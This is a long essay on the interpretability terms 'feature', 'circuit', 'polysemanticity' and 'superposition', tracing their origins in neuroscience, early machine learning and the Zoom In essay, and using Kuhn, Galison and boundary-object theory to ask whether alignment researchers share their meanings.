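# "Feature", "circuit", "superposition" and "polysemanticity" as a shared language in AI alignment research

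## The four words and what it takes to share a scientific language

Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside trained neural networks. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, are interested in it because nobody writes a network's internal procedure by hand. Training produces it as a very long list of numbers. People trying to make sense of those numbers rely on four words. "Feature" and "circuit" name the parts they hope to find in a network, while "polysemanticity" and "superposition" name the main obstacles to finding them.

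Researchers who disagree about how hard alignment is, and about what would count as progress on it, all use these words. They may share a scientific language, or they may mean different things by them without having noticed.

### A network with three neurons

We can introduce the vocabulary with a network small enough to work out by hand. Its input is two numbers, the brightness of a left pixel and that of a right pixel. A *neuron* multiplies each number it receives by a fixed *weight*, adds up the results, and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. Neuron A gives the left pixel a weight of 1 and the right pixel a weight of −1, so it outputs the difference when the left pixel is brighter and zero otherwise. Neuron B has the same weights the other way round. A and B form a *layer*. Neuron C, in the next layer, adds their outputs.

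If the left pixel is 0.9 and the right pixel is 0.2, A outputs 0.7, B outputs 0, and C outputs 0.7. If the pixels are swapped, A outputs 0, B outputs 0.7, and C still outputs 0.7. The number a neuron outputs is its *activation*. Researchers also use the word for the list of a whole layer's outputs, which for A and B is (0.7, 0) before the swap and (0, 0.7) after it. Each list is a point on a plane with one axis for each neuron. A *direction* on that plane is a weighted combination of the neurons. A alone is a direction, and so is A plus B, which C computes and which measures how much the pixels differ, whichever is brighter. Real networks have far more neurons, and training sets their weights automatically.

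All four words appear in *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay from a group then at OpenAI that had spent thousands of hours on the neurons of InceptionV1, an image classifier. A *feature* is, roughly, something about the input that the network represents, such as the presence of a curve. The group held that features correspond to directions. A *circuit* is a set of features together with the weights that connect them. The three-neuron network is a circuit in which "brighter on the left" and "brighter on the right" feed into "there is an edge here". InceptionV1 contains a larger version of the same design, in which separate pathways detect left-facing and right-facing dog heads, inhibit each other, and then merge into neurons that respond to both.

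A neuron is *polysemantic* if it responds to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. Polysemantic neurons make circuits hard to read. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the one weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

*Superposition* is the representation of more features than a layer has dimensions, in directions that are not all at right angles. The plane of A and B has only two directions at right angles, so a third feature would overlap with the others and add a false signal, called *interference*, to their readouts. Layers with many neurons can represent many more features with little interference, because the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Olah and colleagues inferred superposition from a car detector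 in InceptionV1. One layer has a neuron that responds to windows above wheels, but in the next layer the car signal is spread over several neurons that seem mainly to detect dogs. Olah and colleagues suggested that this saves neurons and does little harm as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together.

"Polysemantic" describes what an observer sees at a neuron, and "superposition" is a hypothesis about why. "Feature" has a less stable meaning. It can refer to a property of a picture, a mathematical rule or a place in a network, and the meaning can change within a single paragraph. The glossary in *Zoom In* defines a feature as "a scalar function of the input", meaning any rule that turns an input into one number, and adds that the features in the essay are directions and often single neurons.

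### Who uses the words

The people who use this vocabulary fall into at least three camps, which differ in what they expect interpretability to deliver.

Researchers who reverse-engineer models empirically expect interpretability to uncover mechanisms. Olah and colleagues compared their work to early cell biology and wanted claims about circuits to meet the standards of a natural science. By that standard, anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what editing its weights will change. In *Mechanistic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda (2024) described the core hypothesis as the belief that models learn algorithms people can understand. Training doesn't reward models for making those algorithms legible, so researchers have to recover them, much as they might recover the logic of a compiled program.

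Theory-first researchers start by seeking a mathematical account of what an agent is, or of why a mind would divide the world into some concepts and not others. They hope to use interpretability to test such an account on a real system, or to find in that system the things the account describes, such as a goal.

The pragmatic camp judges methods by their usefulness. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering. It would work directly on problems that stand in the way of a safe outcome from advanced AI, and measure its progress on proxy tasks, which are testable stand-ins for those problems. Nanda, who runs the team, had told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that he had become "a big convert to probes", simple classifiers that read one property off a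 network's activations. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers do work of this kind. In a comment under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader objected, as a theorist could, that it is nearly impossible to say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will matter, and asked the team to imagine Newton forecasting the uses of mechanics before he had invented it.

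Researchers can move between these positions. Nanda described the reverse engineers' hope in July 2024, and seventeen months later, in a talk published as *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he explained why his team had given up the ambitious form of it. Researchers who change position like this keep using the same words, but it is not obvious whether they still mean the same things by them.

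### Three accounts of words that cross a border

Older sciences have also had to develop a shared language, and the people who study them disagree about how this usually goes. The historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn gave the most pessimistic account. He took the term *incommensurable*, "having no common measure", from Greek geometry, where it describes the side and diagonal of a square, and applied it to rival scientific theories. For example, followers of Ptolemy counted the sun as a planet but not the earth, while Copernicans counted the earth but not the sun.

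Kuhn later narrowed incommensurability to differences in classification, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*. Two communities are incommensurable when they sort the same objects into kinds that cut across each other, so that neither can add the other's kinds to its own list. He also came to think that the problem arises between neighbouring specialties of the same period, not only across a scientific revolution. This later version is the one relevant to alignment research. Kuhn held that translation between incommensurable theories fails, though he never claimed that they can't be compared. His remedy was to become bilingual by learning both vocabularies and keeping them apart.

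In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn tells of an investigator who asked a distinguished physicist and an eminent chemist whether a single atom of helium is a molecule. Both answered without hesitation. The chemist said yes because helium behaves like a molecule in the kinetic theory of gases, but the physicist said no because it shows no molecular spectrum. They disagreed because they had learned the word by using it to solve different problems.

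This predicts that two groups who share a word will agree on the standard cases and disagree on the unusual ones. Exchanging definitions will not resolve the disagreement, because each definition depends on other words from the same theory. But Kuhn also observed that scientists can agree that a piece of work is exemplary while disagreeing, sometimes without realizing it, about what makes it so. Two camps could both admire the analysis of curve detectors in InceptionV1 and draw different lessons from it. Olah and colleagues thought interpretability resembled the fields Kuhn called pre-paradigmatic, in which researchers have not settled what they are studying or how to judge results.

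In *Trading Zone*, the historian of physics Peter Galison thought Kuhn's picture failed to match what physicists do. In the early twentieth century, Max Abraham, Hendrik Lorentz and Albert Einstein meant different things by "mass". Abraham and Lorentz held that an electron's mass came entirely from its interaction with its own electromagnetic field, and Einstein rejected that programme. Yet all three accepted that measurements of fast electrons bending in electric and magnetic fields were relevant to which theory was right. When one set of results went against Lorentz, he conceded that he was "at the end of [his] Latin", meaning that he was at a loss. Einstein doubted how well the experiment had been done, but not its relevance. The theorists shared a way to test their claims about mass without sharing a concept of it.

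Galison calls the setting for this sort of exchange a *trading zone*. Anthropologists know of peoples who trade successfully even though the goods, and sometimes the act of trading, mean different things to them. When such peoples meet often, they may develop a *contact language*. A *pidgin* is a contact language that speakers build for a limited purpose by simplifying and combining parts of their own languages. If a pidgin grows rich enough for children to learn it as their native language, it has become a *creole*.

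His main case is the wartime radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which opened in late 1940 and employed 3,900 people by the end of the war. Radio engineers were used to calculating with resistors and capacitors, but microwaves have wavelengths about as long as those components, so the energy radiates away and the usual rules fail. Theoretical physicists could describe the fields inside a microwave cavity with Maxwell's equations, but working through them afresh for every component was impractical for designing a radar set. The physicist Julian Schwinger borrowed the engineers' *equivalent circuit*, a simple imaginary circuit that gives the same output for the same input as the real object and leaves out everything else about it. Physicists could calculate its values from field theory, and engineers could use it directly in their algebra.

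Galison insists that this was not translation, because the new terms linked pieces of theory and hardware that neither side had worked with before. After the war, students could train in microwave electronics without belonging to field theory or traditional radio engineering. In Galison's terms, the pidgin had by then become a creole. The exchange also changed the people who took part in it. Schwinger later credited his radar work with the habit of separating what an experiment can probe from what it cannot, which he carried into quantum electrodynamics.

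A two-volume physics textbook from the 1960s offers a closer parallel to the trouble with "feature". James Bjorken and Sidney Drell wrote the first volume for experimenters and the second for theorists. In the first, the symbol ψ stands for the wave function of a single particle, and in the second it stands for a field of operators that create and destroy particles at every point in space and time. Readers of the two volumes agree about how to calculate the scattering of a photon off an electron, even though they disagree about what exists.

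Galison's account therefore predicts that a shared word will have a thin common meaning, fixed by procedures that both groups can carry out, and thicker private meanings that need never match. The groups do have to exchange something, but the exchange can start very small. Galison's *Trading with the Enemy* describes string theorists and geometers around 1990 who found each other's methods incomprehensible but had both calculated the same quantity, the number of curves of a certain type. The physicists got 317,206,375 and the mathematicians got 2,682,549,425. The mathematicians then found an error in their computer program, and their corrected figure matched the physicists'. The two groups went on to write papers and hold conferences together.

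Contact of that kind takes conversation, but Star and Griesemer (1989), in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, describe cooperation that needs much less of it. They studied a zoology museum at Berkeley whose director, Joseph Grinnell, depended on amateur collectors, trappers, university administrators and a wealthy patron, most of whom had little use for his ecological theories. Strict rules for labelling specimens helped hold the enterprise together, and so did a stock of *boundary objects*, which are flexible enough for each group to use in its own way and stable enough for all of them to recognise. Amateurs and conservationists drew maps of California that showed trails and campsites, while professional biologists filled the same outline with shaded "life zones". Star and Griesemer also count concepts as boundary objects, such as "species", which describes no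 individual specimen exactly and is useful across groups because it is fairly vague.

On this view, a shared word will have a loose meaning in joint use and a strict one inside each group, and the looseness lets different groups use it. According to *The Boundaries of Boundary Objects*, Star warned in 2010 that boundary objects arise where members of different communities have to work together, and that flexible interpretation alone does not make something a boundary object. Galison, Star and Griesemer mostly studied ventures that succeeded, so their cases show that cooperation without agreement is possible but give little idea of how often it fails.

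### A test in three parts

The three accounts disagree about outcomes, but they point to the same places to look. For any two users of a word, one can ask:

- Do they pick out the same things with it?
- Do they draw the same inferences from it?
- Do they accept the same counterexamples to claims that contain it?

Picking things out and drawing inferences are separate questions because people can be good at one and bad at the other. *Avoiding Conflict*, a paper on how speakers coordinate without conceptual agreement, uses the philosopher Diego Marconi's distinction between referential and inferential competence with words, and cites evidence that brain damage can impair one and spare the other. Counterexamples need a separate question because two people can agree on every case they have met and still disagree about what would prove them wrong.

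If the answer to all three questions is yes, the users have *shared meaning*. If any answer is no, but both sides know it and can still settle the questions that arise in their joint work, they have a *known difference with local coordination*, as the radar builders did. If any answer is no and neither side has noticed, they are in *false agreement*. Groups that know they differ and do no work together just have two different words that are spelled the same. The physicist and the chemist were presumably in false agreement about "molecule" until someone asked them about helium. Comparing their answers would then have given them a known difference without changing what either of them meant.

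Some evidence suggests that false agreement is common. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked 1,799 people questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. Participants saw each question twice and guessed how many people in a hundred would give the same answer as they did. They agreed with their own earlier answers 88% of the time, but two participants picked at random agreed with each other only about half the time. People also consistently overestimated how many others would answer as they did. Marti and colleagues estimated from the responses that at least ten to thirty measurably different versions of a common noun's meaning are in circulation. The participants were members of the public judging animals and politicians. Specialists who publish definitions may do better, though the physicist and the chemist were specialists too.

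The three-neuron network contains a case like the helium atom, where two definitions of "feature" conflict. A's activation minus B's equals the left pixel's brightness minus the right's, so an observer can use this direction to tell which pixel is brighter. But C adds A and B, so its output is the same whichever pixel is brighter, and nothing later in the network uses the information. Someone who follows the glossary in *Zoom In* can call this direction a feature, since it is a function of the input and responds to a property that is easy to state. Someone who reserves the word for what a network uses would say it isn't one. The two could discuss edge detectors without noticing this disagreement, because both would call an edge detector a feature.

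## Historical texts: where "feature" and "circuit" came from

The disagreement over whether A minus B is a feature goes back to older uses of the word. When *Zoom In* appeared in 2020, people who study vision in animals and machines had been talking about features for about sixty years. They used the word for a property of the world, a pattern in a set of data, or the cell or program that picks out the property or pattern. "Circuit" came from the study of brain wiring and of regulation inside cells. Researchers who learned these words in different fields brought different assumptions to interpretability.

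### Feature detectors in frogs and cats

Physiologists had generally assumed that the eye sends the brain something like a point-by-point copy of the light that falls on it. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) tested whether the eye itself detects patterns. They recorded from single fibres of a frog's optic nerve while moving small objects in front of the frog, and found four main types of fibre. One responds to a sharp edge, moving or still, another to a small dark object with a curved boundary, another to a moving edge, and the last to a drop in brightness.

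A fibre that responds to small dark objects did not respond when Lettvin and his co-workers waved a colour photograph of grass and flowers in front of the eye. It responded well when a fly-sized object moved across the photograph, but not when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together. They said they were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers".

In their account, a fibre "measures a certain feature of the whole distribution of light" in its part of the retina, so the feature is a property of the light. To find out which feature a fibre measures, they showed the frog many kinds of stimulus, worked out which quality excited the fibre most, and named the fibre after that quality. This method works only if the experimenters try the right stimuli. The name "bug perceiver" also refers to the animal that produces the pattern of light, rather than to the pattern itself.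 The fibres responded to objects moved with magnets too, so strictly speaking they don't detect bugs. But the difference hardly matters to a frog, which will starve to death surrounded by food that doesn't move and will leap at anything insect-sized that moves like an insect.

Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, relied on a more cautious notion, the *receptive field*, which is the region of the retina or visual field where light can influence a cell's firing. They recorded from 303 cells in the visual cortex of cats and classified 233 as "simple". The receptive field of a simple cell divides into regions where light excites the cell and regions where light inhibits it, with straight boundaries between them. A map of these regions, made with small spots of light, can be used to predict roughly how the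 cell will respond to other shapes. Many simple cells respond best to a narrow slit of light at a particular angle, and turning the slit by more than 5 or 10 degrees usually weakens the response greatly or abolishes it.

The other 70 cells, which Hubel and Wiesel called "complex", did not allow such predictions. One responded to a horizontal slit anywhere in its field but not to a round spot of any size, so they had to try one shape after another until they found one that worked. They warned that with this method an experimenter may think the best stimulus is more complicated, or simpler, than it really is.

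By the 1970s "feature detector" was a standard term. In the textbook chapter *Neural Analysis*, Mollon (1977) wrote of neurons that detect features "of the physical environment" because those features either matter to the animal's survival or help it identify objects. A feature in this sense is part of the world, no longer just a pattern of light on the retina. Mollon also pointed out that an experimenter can never know that she has tried every stimulus that might excite a cell. One group had found a neuron in a macaque that responded best to the silhouette of a monkey's hand. But the silhouette closely resembles a striped grating, and gratings were later found to produce strong responses in the primary visual areas. The recordings therefore did not show whether the neuron detected a hand or a set of stripes.

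Some theorists nevertheless expected the progression from spots to edges to shapes to end in single cells that each responded to a particular object or person, which they called gnostic units or grandmother cells. The vision scientist Horace Barlow set out a "neuron doctrine" for perception in 1972. According to The Information Philosopher's *Horace Barlow*, the first of the doctrine's five "dogmas" was that understanding nervous function requires looking at interactions between cells, not anything larger or smaller.

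### Features in machine learning

Machine learning was tied to the study of brains and nervous systems from the start. Lettvin and colleagues thanked Oliver Selfridge, whose experiments with pattern-recognising machines had "helped drive" them to study the frog. Rosenblatt (1962) described the perceptron, an early network that learns by adjusting its weights, as "first and foremost a brain model" and not an invention for recognising patterns.

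Selfridge designed a program in which many simple processes run in parallel. In the textbook version, as in Oxford University Press' *Sensation & Perception, 4e*, the processes are demons. Each "feature demon" looks for one element of a letter, such as a vertical line. Each "cognitive demon" stands for a letter and shouts louder the more of its elements are present, and a "decision demon" picks the loudest. Selfridge called the feature demons "computational demons", so the name "feature demon" seems to have come later. A feature here is whatever a demon computes, so features belong to the detectors. In *Pandemonium*, Selfridge (1959) gave a practical reason for dividing the work this way. He thought a collection of "quasi-independent modules" was easier to modify than a machine whose parts all interact at once.

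In *Determination and detection of features in patterns* (1963), Block, Nilsson and Duda treated features as parts of the data. They wanted a way to train the first layer of a perceptron. Given a set of patterns, they looked for simpler patterns that they could overlay to rebuild all the originals.

If the patterns are the capital letters E, F and L, a person would probably choose the individual strokes as features. But F laid over L makes E, so the smallest set of features that can form all three letters is F and L themselves. If we add the letter I, drawn as a plain vertical stroke, the smallest set has three features, which can be either the whole letters F, L and I or the vertical stroke, the pair of bars in F, and the foot of L. The features therefore depend on which patterns are in the collection. Block and colleagues found two algorithms that work for restricted kinds of collection,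 but did not solve the general problem of finding a minimal set.

In everyday machine learning, "feature" often just means an input variable. In a table of house sales, floor area and number of bedrooms are features because somebody chose to record them. In this sense, the features of the three-neuron network are the brightnesses of its two pixels. There is no question whether the network represents them, since they are its inputs.

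Before deep learning took over computer vision in the 2010s, researchers usually wrote procedures to compute more useful numbers from an image's raw pixels, and gave those numbers to a classifier. The best known of these procedures is David Lowe's scale-invariant feature transform (SIFT), which finds distinctive points in an image and describes the surroundings of each one. The standard description has 128 numbers, which record how strongly brightness changes in each of eight directions in each cell of a four-by-four grid. Vision researchers call both the point and its description a feature. They judged features by whether they helped to match or classify images, and did not expect the 128 numbers to mean anything to a person.

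Deep learning replaced the hand-written procedure with training. In what the journal Distill calls the "original narrative" of deep learning, each neuron combines the features of the preceding layer into something more abstract and meaningful. The network learns these features in training, so researchers have to look inside it to find out what they are.

By 2020 researchers disagreed about whether neurons were meaningful. Olah and colleagues report that some took the existence of meaningful neurons almost for granted, while others thought that networks respond mainly to texture or to patterns people can't perceive. One of the sceptical papers Olah and colleagues cite is *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues. An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a network misclassifies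 it. Ilyas and colleagues argued that many such alterations exploit patterns that help to predict the right label, and they called these patterns features even though people can't see them.

### Circuits, from wiring to weights

In electrical engineering, a circuit is a closed path that current can flow around. Neuroscientists use the word for groups of connected nerve cells, and for a long time they had to guess at most of the connections. Hubel and Wiesel proposed that a simple cell takes its input from cells in the lateral geniculate body, a relay between the eye and the cortex, and that the round receptive fields of these cells lie along a line. They suggested that a complex cell takes its input from several simple cells that respond best to edges at the same angle in slightly different positions. An edge at that angle would then excite at least one of the simple cells wherever it fell,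 and so excite the complex cell. Hubel and Wiesel had measured the cells' responses but not the connections between them, and they called the schemes "obviously tentative".

Fifteen years later Mollon thought the account was probably wrong, though he still recommended it to students for its "beautiful simplicity". Some complex cells respond to a stimulus sooner than any simple cell in the same sample, which is hard to explain if the signal has to pass through simple cells first. He wrote that physiologists had a good idea of what triggers neurons at different levels but knew very little about the connections that produce those preferences.

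Systems biologists who study gene regulation started from the connections between genes. In *Network motifs in the transcriptional regulation network of Escherichia coli* (2002), a paper from Uri Alon's laboratory at the Weizmann Institute, Shen-Orr, Milo and colleagues worked with a map of which proteins regulate which genes in a bacterium. They found three *network motifs*, small patterns of connection that recur far more often than they would in a randomised network.

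One motif is the feedforward loop. In a common form, protein X switches on the gene for protein Y, and gene Z turns on only when X and Y are both active. When a signal activates X, Y takes time to accumulate, so Z turns on after a delay. When the signal stops, Z turns off at once. The loop therefore filters out brief signals. Experimenters measured a delay of about 20 minutes in the genes that let *E. coli* feed on the sugar arabinose, roughly the length of the false signals that occur when the bacterium's growing conditions change. According to the Weizmann Institute's *Network motifs*, each motif can serve as "an elementary circuit with a defined function", and evolution seems to have converged on the same ones repeatedly.

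Olah and colleagues applied the word to neural networks, defining a circuit as "a subgraph of a neural network", meaning some of its units and the weights between them. Researchers don't have to trace or guess at these connections, because a trained network is a file that lists all of them, but they start out not knowing what the units respond to. Hubel and Wiesel, by contrast, could measure what cells responded to and had to infer how they were connected.

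The nodes also differ. In a brain circuit, each node is a cell, and in Alon's maps it is a gene or a group of genes. In *Zoom In*, a node can be a neuron or a direction. A direction can't be found by listing the network's parts, so a researcher has to choose it, and different choices give different diagrams of the same weights. Timing also plays no role in InceptionV1's circuits. The network passes each image through its layers once, without loops, so it has nothing like the delay that makes the feedforward loop useful to a bacterium.

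### The claims and definitions in "Zoom In"

The essay makes three claims, which Olah and colleagues call speculative:

1. Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks. They correspond to directions, and people can study and understand them rigorously.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also study and understand rigorously.
3. Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. The essay's name for this is *universality*.

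Olah and his co-authors present their three claims alongside the cell theory that Theodor Schwann put forward in 1839. Biology textbooks also credit Schwann with three claims: that the cell is the unit of living things, that it is both a distinct entity and a building block, and that cells form much as crystals do. The last claim was badly wrong. Olah and his co-authors find this encouraging, because a strong claim can be worth stating even if it might be false.

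The comparison with cells also suggests that researchers could agree on which features a network has, but the essay does not argue for this. Cells have boundaries, so two biologists looking through a microscope will usually count the same ones. A layer of a network has infinitely many directions, and the definition of a direction does not determine which of them are features. Calling features the fundamental unit therefore assumes that something else will determine this.

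Olah and colleagues intend the claims both as empirical claims about what networks are like and as "normative claims about how it's useful to understand them". Either kind could be true without the other. If somebody showed that much of a network's computation doesn't divide into features, the empirical claim would fail, but looking for features might still be the most useful way to study the network. And even if networks do consist of features, people might still learn what they need to know faster with another method. A theorist and a pragmatist can therefore agree that features are the fundamental unit but accept different evidence against that claim.

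The evidence for universality was thin, and the essay calls it anecdotal. It shows two low-level features, curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors, in four vision networks. High-low frequency detectors respond when one side of their receptive field contains a fine pattern and the other a coarse one. If universality proved false, circuits research could continue, but it might have to focus on a few important models. Olah and his co-authors compare this to studying cells in a world where every species had completely different organelles.

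The glossary defines a feature as a scalar function of the input, which covers almost anything, including the brightness of one pixel, the average brightness of all of them, or A minus B. A *meaningful feature* has to respond "genuinely" to a property of the input that a person could put into words, such as a curve or a floppy ear. In this definition, the feature responds to a property. In 1959, Lettvin and colleagues had instead used "feature" for what a fibre measures and responds to.

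*Zoom In* follows the newer usage inconsistently. It lists "edge or curve detectors" among the features of early layers, so a feature is a kind of detector, but it also says that the neurons in a family detect "the same curve feature" in different orientations, where the feature is the thing detected. This rarely causes confusion, because a good detector is active only when the thing it detects is present. The difference matters when the detector makes mistakes. The glossary allows a meaningful feature to be "noisy or imperfect", which can describe a detector but not the presence of a curve.

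"Circuit" has a looser and a stricter sense too. Ten neurons picked at random from two adjacent layers form a circuit under the glossary's definition. They would probably not qualify under the essay's other description of circuits, as sets of "tightly linked features" and the weights between them. Neither definition requires a circuit to do an identifiable job, although every example in the essay does one.

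### The case of the curve detectors

The most detailed example in *Zoom In* is a family of neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1. Each responds to curves of a different orientation, with a radius of about 60 pixels. *Zoom In* focuses on curves because they fall between edge detectors, which most researchers accepted that networks contain, and detectors for ears or faces, which many doubted. The essay gives seven arguments that these neurons detect curves.

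| Argument | What the researchers did and found | Origin of the method |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualization | Adjusted an image to make the neuron respond more and more strongly, and reliably got curves | Machine learning |
| Dataset examples | Collected the photographs that excite the neuron most, and found curves at the expected orientation | Visual neuroscience |
| Synthetic examples | Drew curves with varied orientations, curvatures and backgrounds, and got responses only near the expected orientation | Visual neuroscience |
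| Joint tuning | Rotated images that excite one neuron, and saw the next neuron in the family take over as the first faded | Visual neuroscience, where it descends from tuning curves |
| Feature implementation | Read a procedure for detecting curves off the incoming weights | Circuit analysis |
| Feature use | Found that later neurons use the output to detect things with curves in them, such as circles and spirals | Circuit analysis |
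| Handwritten circuit | Set all the weights of a new detector by hand, and got behaviour much like the original's | Circuit analysis |

Olah and colleagues identify dataset examples, synthetic examples and tuning curves as classic methods of visual neuroscience. They thank the neuroscientist Brian Wandell, who had pressed them in 2019 about not using tuning curves. These methods closely resemble physiologists' use of magnets and slits of light on frogs and cats, and they have the weakness that Mollon described. There may always be an untried image that would excite the neuron for a different reason, and Olah and colleagues concede that their seven arguments do not fully exclude this.

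Unlike Mollon's physiologists, the researchers could use the weights to check everything that feeds into a curve detector. They saw no sign of a second cause of firing, though they did not understand the role of many smaller weights. The larger weights are surprisingly easy to interpret. A five-by-five grid of weights connects each of the cruder curve detectors in an earlier layer to each full curve detector. If the two neurons prefer similar orientations, the positive weights trace out a curve, so the later neuron adds up evidence for short pieces of curve along the right path; if they prefer opposite orientations, the weights along the curve are negative. Hubel and Wiesel imagined a simple cell adding up spots along a line in much the same way.

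Even this diagram simplifies the network slightly. The part of InceptionV1 that contains the curve detectors computes the step in two stages, but the essay shows the two sets of weights multiplied together. This leaves out a point where the network replaces negative totals with zero.

Olah and colleagues looked to neuroscience for standards of evidence, and cited Kuhn, because interpretability had no agreed standards. Tom McGrath of DeepMind had pointed out to them that Kuhn's account of a field without a paradigm closely fitted theirs. They quote the machine-learning researcher Ian Goodfellow: "For interpretability, I don't think we even have the right definitions." Some researchers wanted a benchmark for scoring interpretability methods, and others wanted studies with users. Olah and colleagues chose the standards of natural science instead, and accepted that a claim about a small circuit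 covers much less than a claim about the behaviour of a whole model. They used Kuhn's description of an immature field, but not his account of how one word comes to mean different things to different groups, which would have applied quite well to "feature".

### What the borrowed words kept and lost

Physiologists named a unit after the stimulus it responded to most strongly. Researchers who used "feature" for neural networks kept this habit, and with it the expectation that each unit stands for one thing. *Zoom In* reports exceptions, including a neuron that responds to both cats and cars, and treats them as a problem to solve.

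The word lost its connection to an animal's way of life. Lettvin and colleagues could point to the frog's diet when they were tempted to call a fibre a bug perceiver. The nearest equivalent for InceptionV1 is its training task. The network had to distinguish about a hundred kinds of dog, and unsurprisingly, many of its neurons respond to parts of dogs. But training rewards the network only for producing the right label and doesn't determine which of the many patterns that accompany a label it will use. The training task therefore supports a name like "floppy ear detector" less well than the frog's diet supports "bug perceiver".

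The word "feature" kept a sense from machine learning in which a feature need not mean anything to people. "A scalar function of the input" would cover a SIFT number or one of Ilyas's invisible patterns. "Meaningful feature" restores the physiologists' assumption that a feature means something to people. But "feature" usually appears without the adjective in the body of the essay, and readers will tend to read it in the sense they learned first.

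"Circuit" kept the expectation that a system has separable parts with their own functions, much like Selfridge's quasi-independent modules, and that a few designs recur. Olah and colleagues credit systems biology for their term *circuit motif*. One of their motifs is "unioning over cases", as when left-facing and right-facing dog heads are merged. In biology, Shen-Orr and colleagues compared their network with randomised ones to show that a motif was more common than expected by chance. Olah and colleagues did not adopt this test. They call a pattern a motif because they kept seeing it, which may mean that it is common or just that it is easy to notice.

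*Zoom In* says that people have trouble stating their views about networks because they lack clear language for the difference between "a texture detector highly correlated with an object" and "an object detector". Interpretability turned out to need this distinction, but neither "feature" nor "circuit" came with a way to draw it. If every dog in a set of photographs is furry and little else is, a neuron that detects fur and a neuron that detects dogs will respond to almost the same pictures. Two researchers could both say that the network has a dog feature when one of them means a fur detector, and they might not notice the difference until they tested a picture of a hairless dog.

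## Historical texts: where "polysemanticity" and "superposition" came from

Interpretability researchers began to call neurons "polysemantic" because of cases such as a neuron that responds to both cats and cars. This is hard to overlook because cats and cars have little to do with each other. A researcher can more easily mistake a fur detector for a dog detector, since fur and dogs usually appear in the same photographs. The term "superposition" is older. Cognitive scientists were using it in the 1980s for the way networks store several things in the same units, and its meaning has shifted since interpretability researchers took it up.

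### The cat-and-car neuron

The best-known polysemantic neuron is unit 55 in the mixed4e layer of InceptionV1. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) published pictures of what excites it. The usual method adjusts a single image to excite a neuron, which can hide that the neuron responds to several things. They instead generated several images at once, with a penalty for similarity between them. The images showed various kinds of ball for one neuron, and cats, foxes and cars for unit 55.

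They described such neurons as "strange mixtures of ideas" and concluded that neurons may not be the right units for understanding a network. But they had no better unit to offer, and wrote that they had "almost no clue" how to select meaningful directions, or whether any were particularly meaningful.

The name appeared four months later, in what may be its first use for neurons. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) mentioned "poly-semantic" neurons, with a hyphen and quotation marks, and gave "cat" and "car" as the example. As one remedy, it suggested rotating the axes used to describe a layer so that the new axes would have cleaner meanings. Rotation doesn't change the number of axes, so it can give every meaning its own axis only if the layer has no more meanings than neurons. Under the later superposition hypothesis, a layer has more meanings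 than neurons.

By 2020 "polysemantic" had lost its hyphen. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues argued that unit 55 does not respond to something that cats and cars have in common, since the generated images show a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and the shiny fronts of cars. They also distinguished polysemantic neurons from neurons that detect a dog's head in any pose, which respond to the same thing in pictures that look quite different.

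Linguists call a word *polysemous* if its senses are related, like the mouth of a person and the mouth of a river. They call it *homonymy* when unrelated meanings share a form, like the bank of a river and a bank that lends money. In these terms, the dog-head neuron is closer to polysemy and unit 55 to homonymy, so interpretability researchers use "polysemantic" for the cases that linguists would not call polysemous. But they kept the idea that context settles the meaning. A reader works out which bank is meant from the rest of the sentence, and some researchers supposed that the activity of other neurons resolves the ambiguity of a polysemantic one.

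Neuroscientists use the term *mixed selectivity* for cells whose response depends on several aspects of a task at once, such as which picture an animal has seen and which rule it is following. They often regard this as an advantage, because when cells respond to combinations, a later cell can compute many more things from a weighted sum of their responses. The term polysemanticity could apply to the same cells, but interpretability researchers usually treat it as an obstacle and suspect that it results from a shortage of neurons.

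Whether two meanings seem "unrelated" also depends on what the observer knows. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* imagined a direction that tracks the entropy of a physical system. A researcher who knew little thermodynamics would see it respond both when the system gets warmer and when two gases mix, and might conclude that it was polysemantic. Cats and cars are so familiar that researchers are unlikely to have missed a concept that unites them, but it is harder to be sure with the more abstract directions in a language model.

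The relation between "polysemantic" and "feature" soon changed. The glossary in *Zoom In* defines a "polysemantic feature", which makes sense if a feature is any function of the input, since a neuron is then a feature too. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a monosemantic neuron responds to one feature and a polysemantic neuron to many unrelated ones. In this usage, features are the separate meanings of a neuron, so "polysemantic feature" is nearly a contradiction.

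### Older meanings of "superposition"

In physics, a superposition is a sum. When two waves cross, the height of the water at each point is the sum of the heights each wave would produce alone, which doesn't involve a shortage of room. Physicists' usage isn't entirely uniform either. Earl (2020) found in *The philosophical significance of the concept of superposition in quantum field theory* that the concept has a "patchwork" structure.

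The idea of saving room came from *connectionism*, the study of the mind through networks of simple units. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) contrasted *local* representations, in which each thing has its own unit, with *distributed* ones, in which each thing corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units and each unit helps represent many things.

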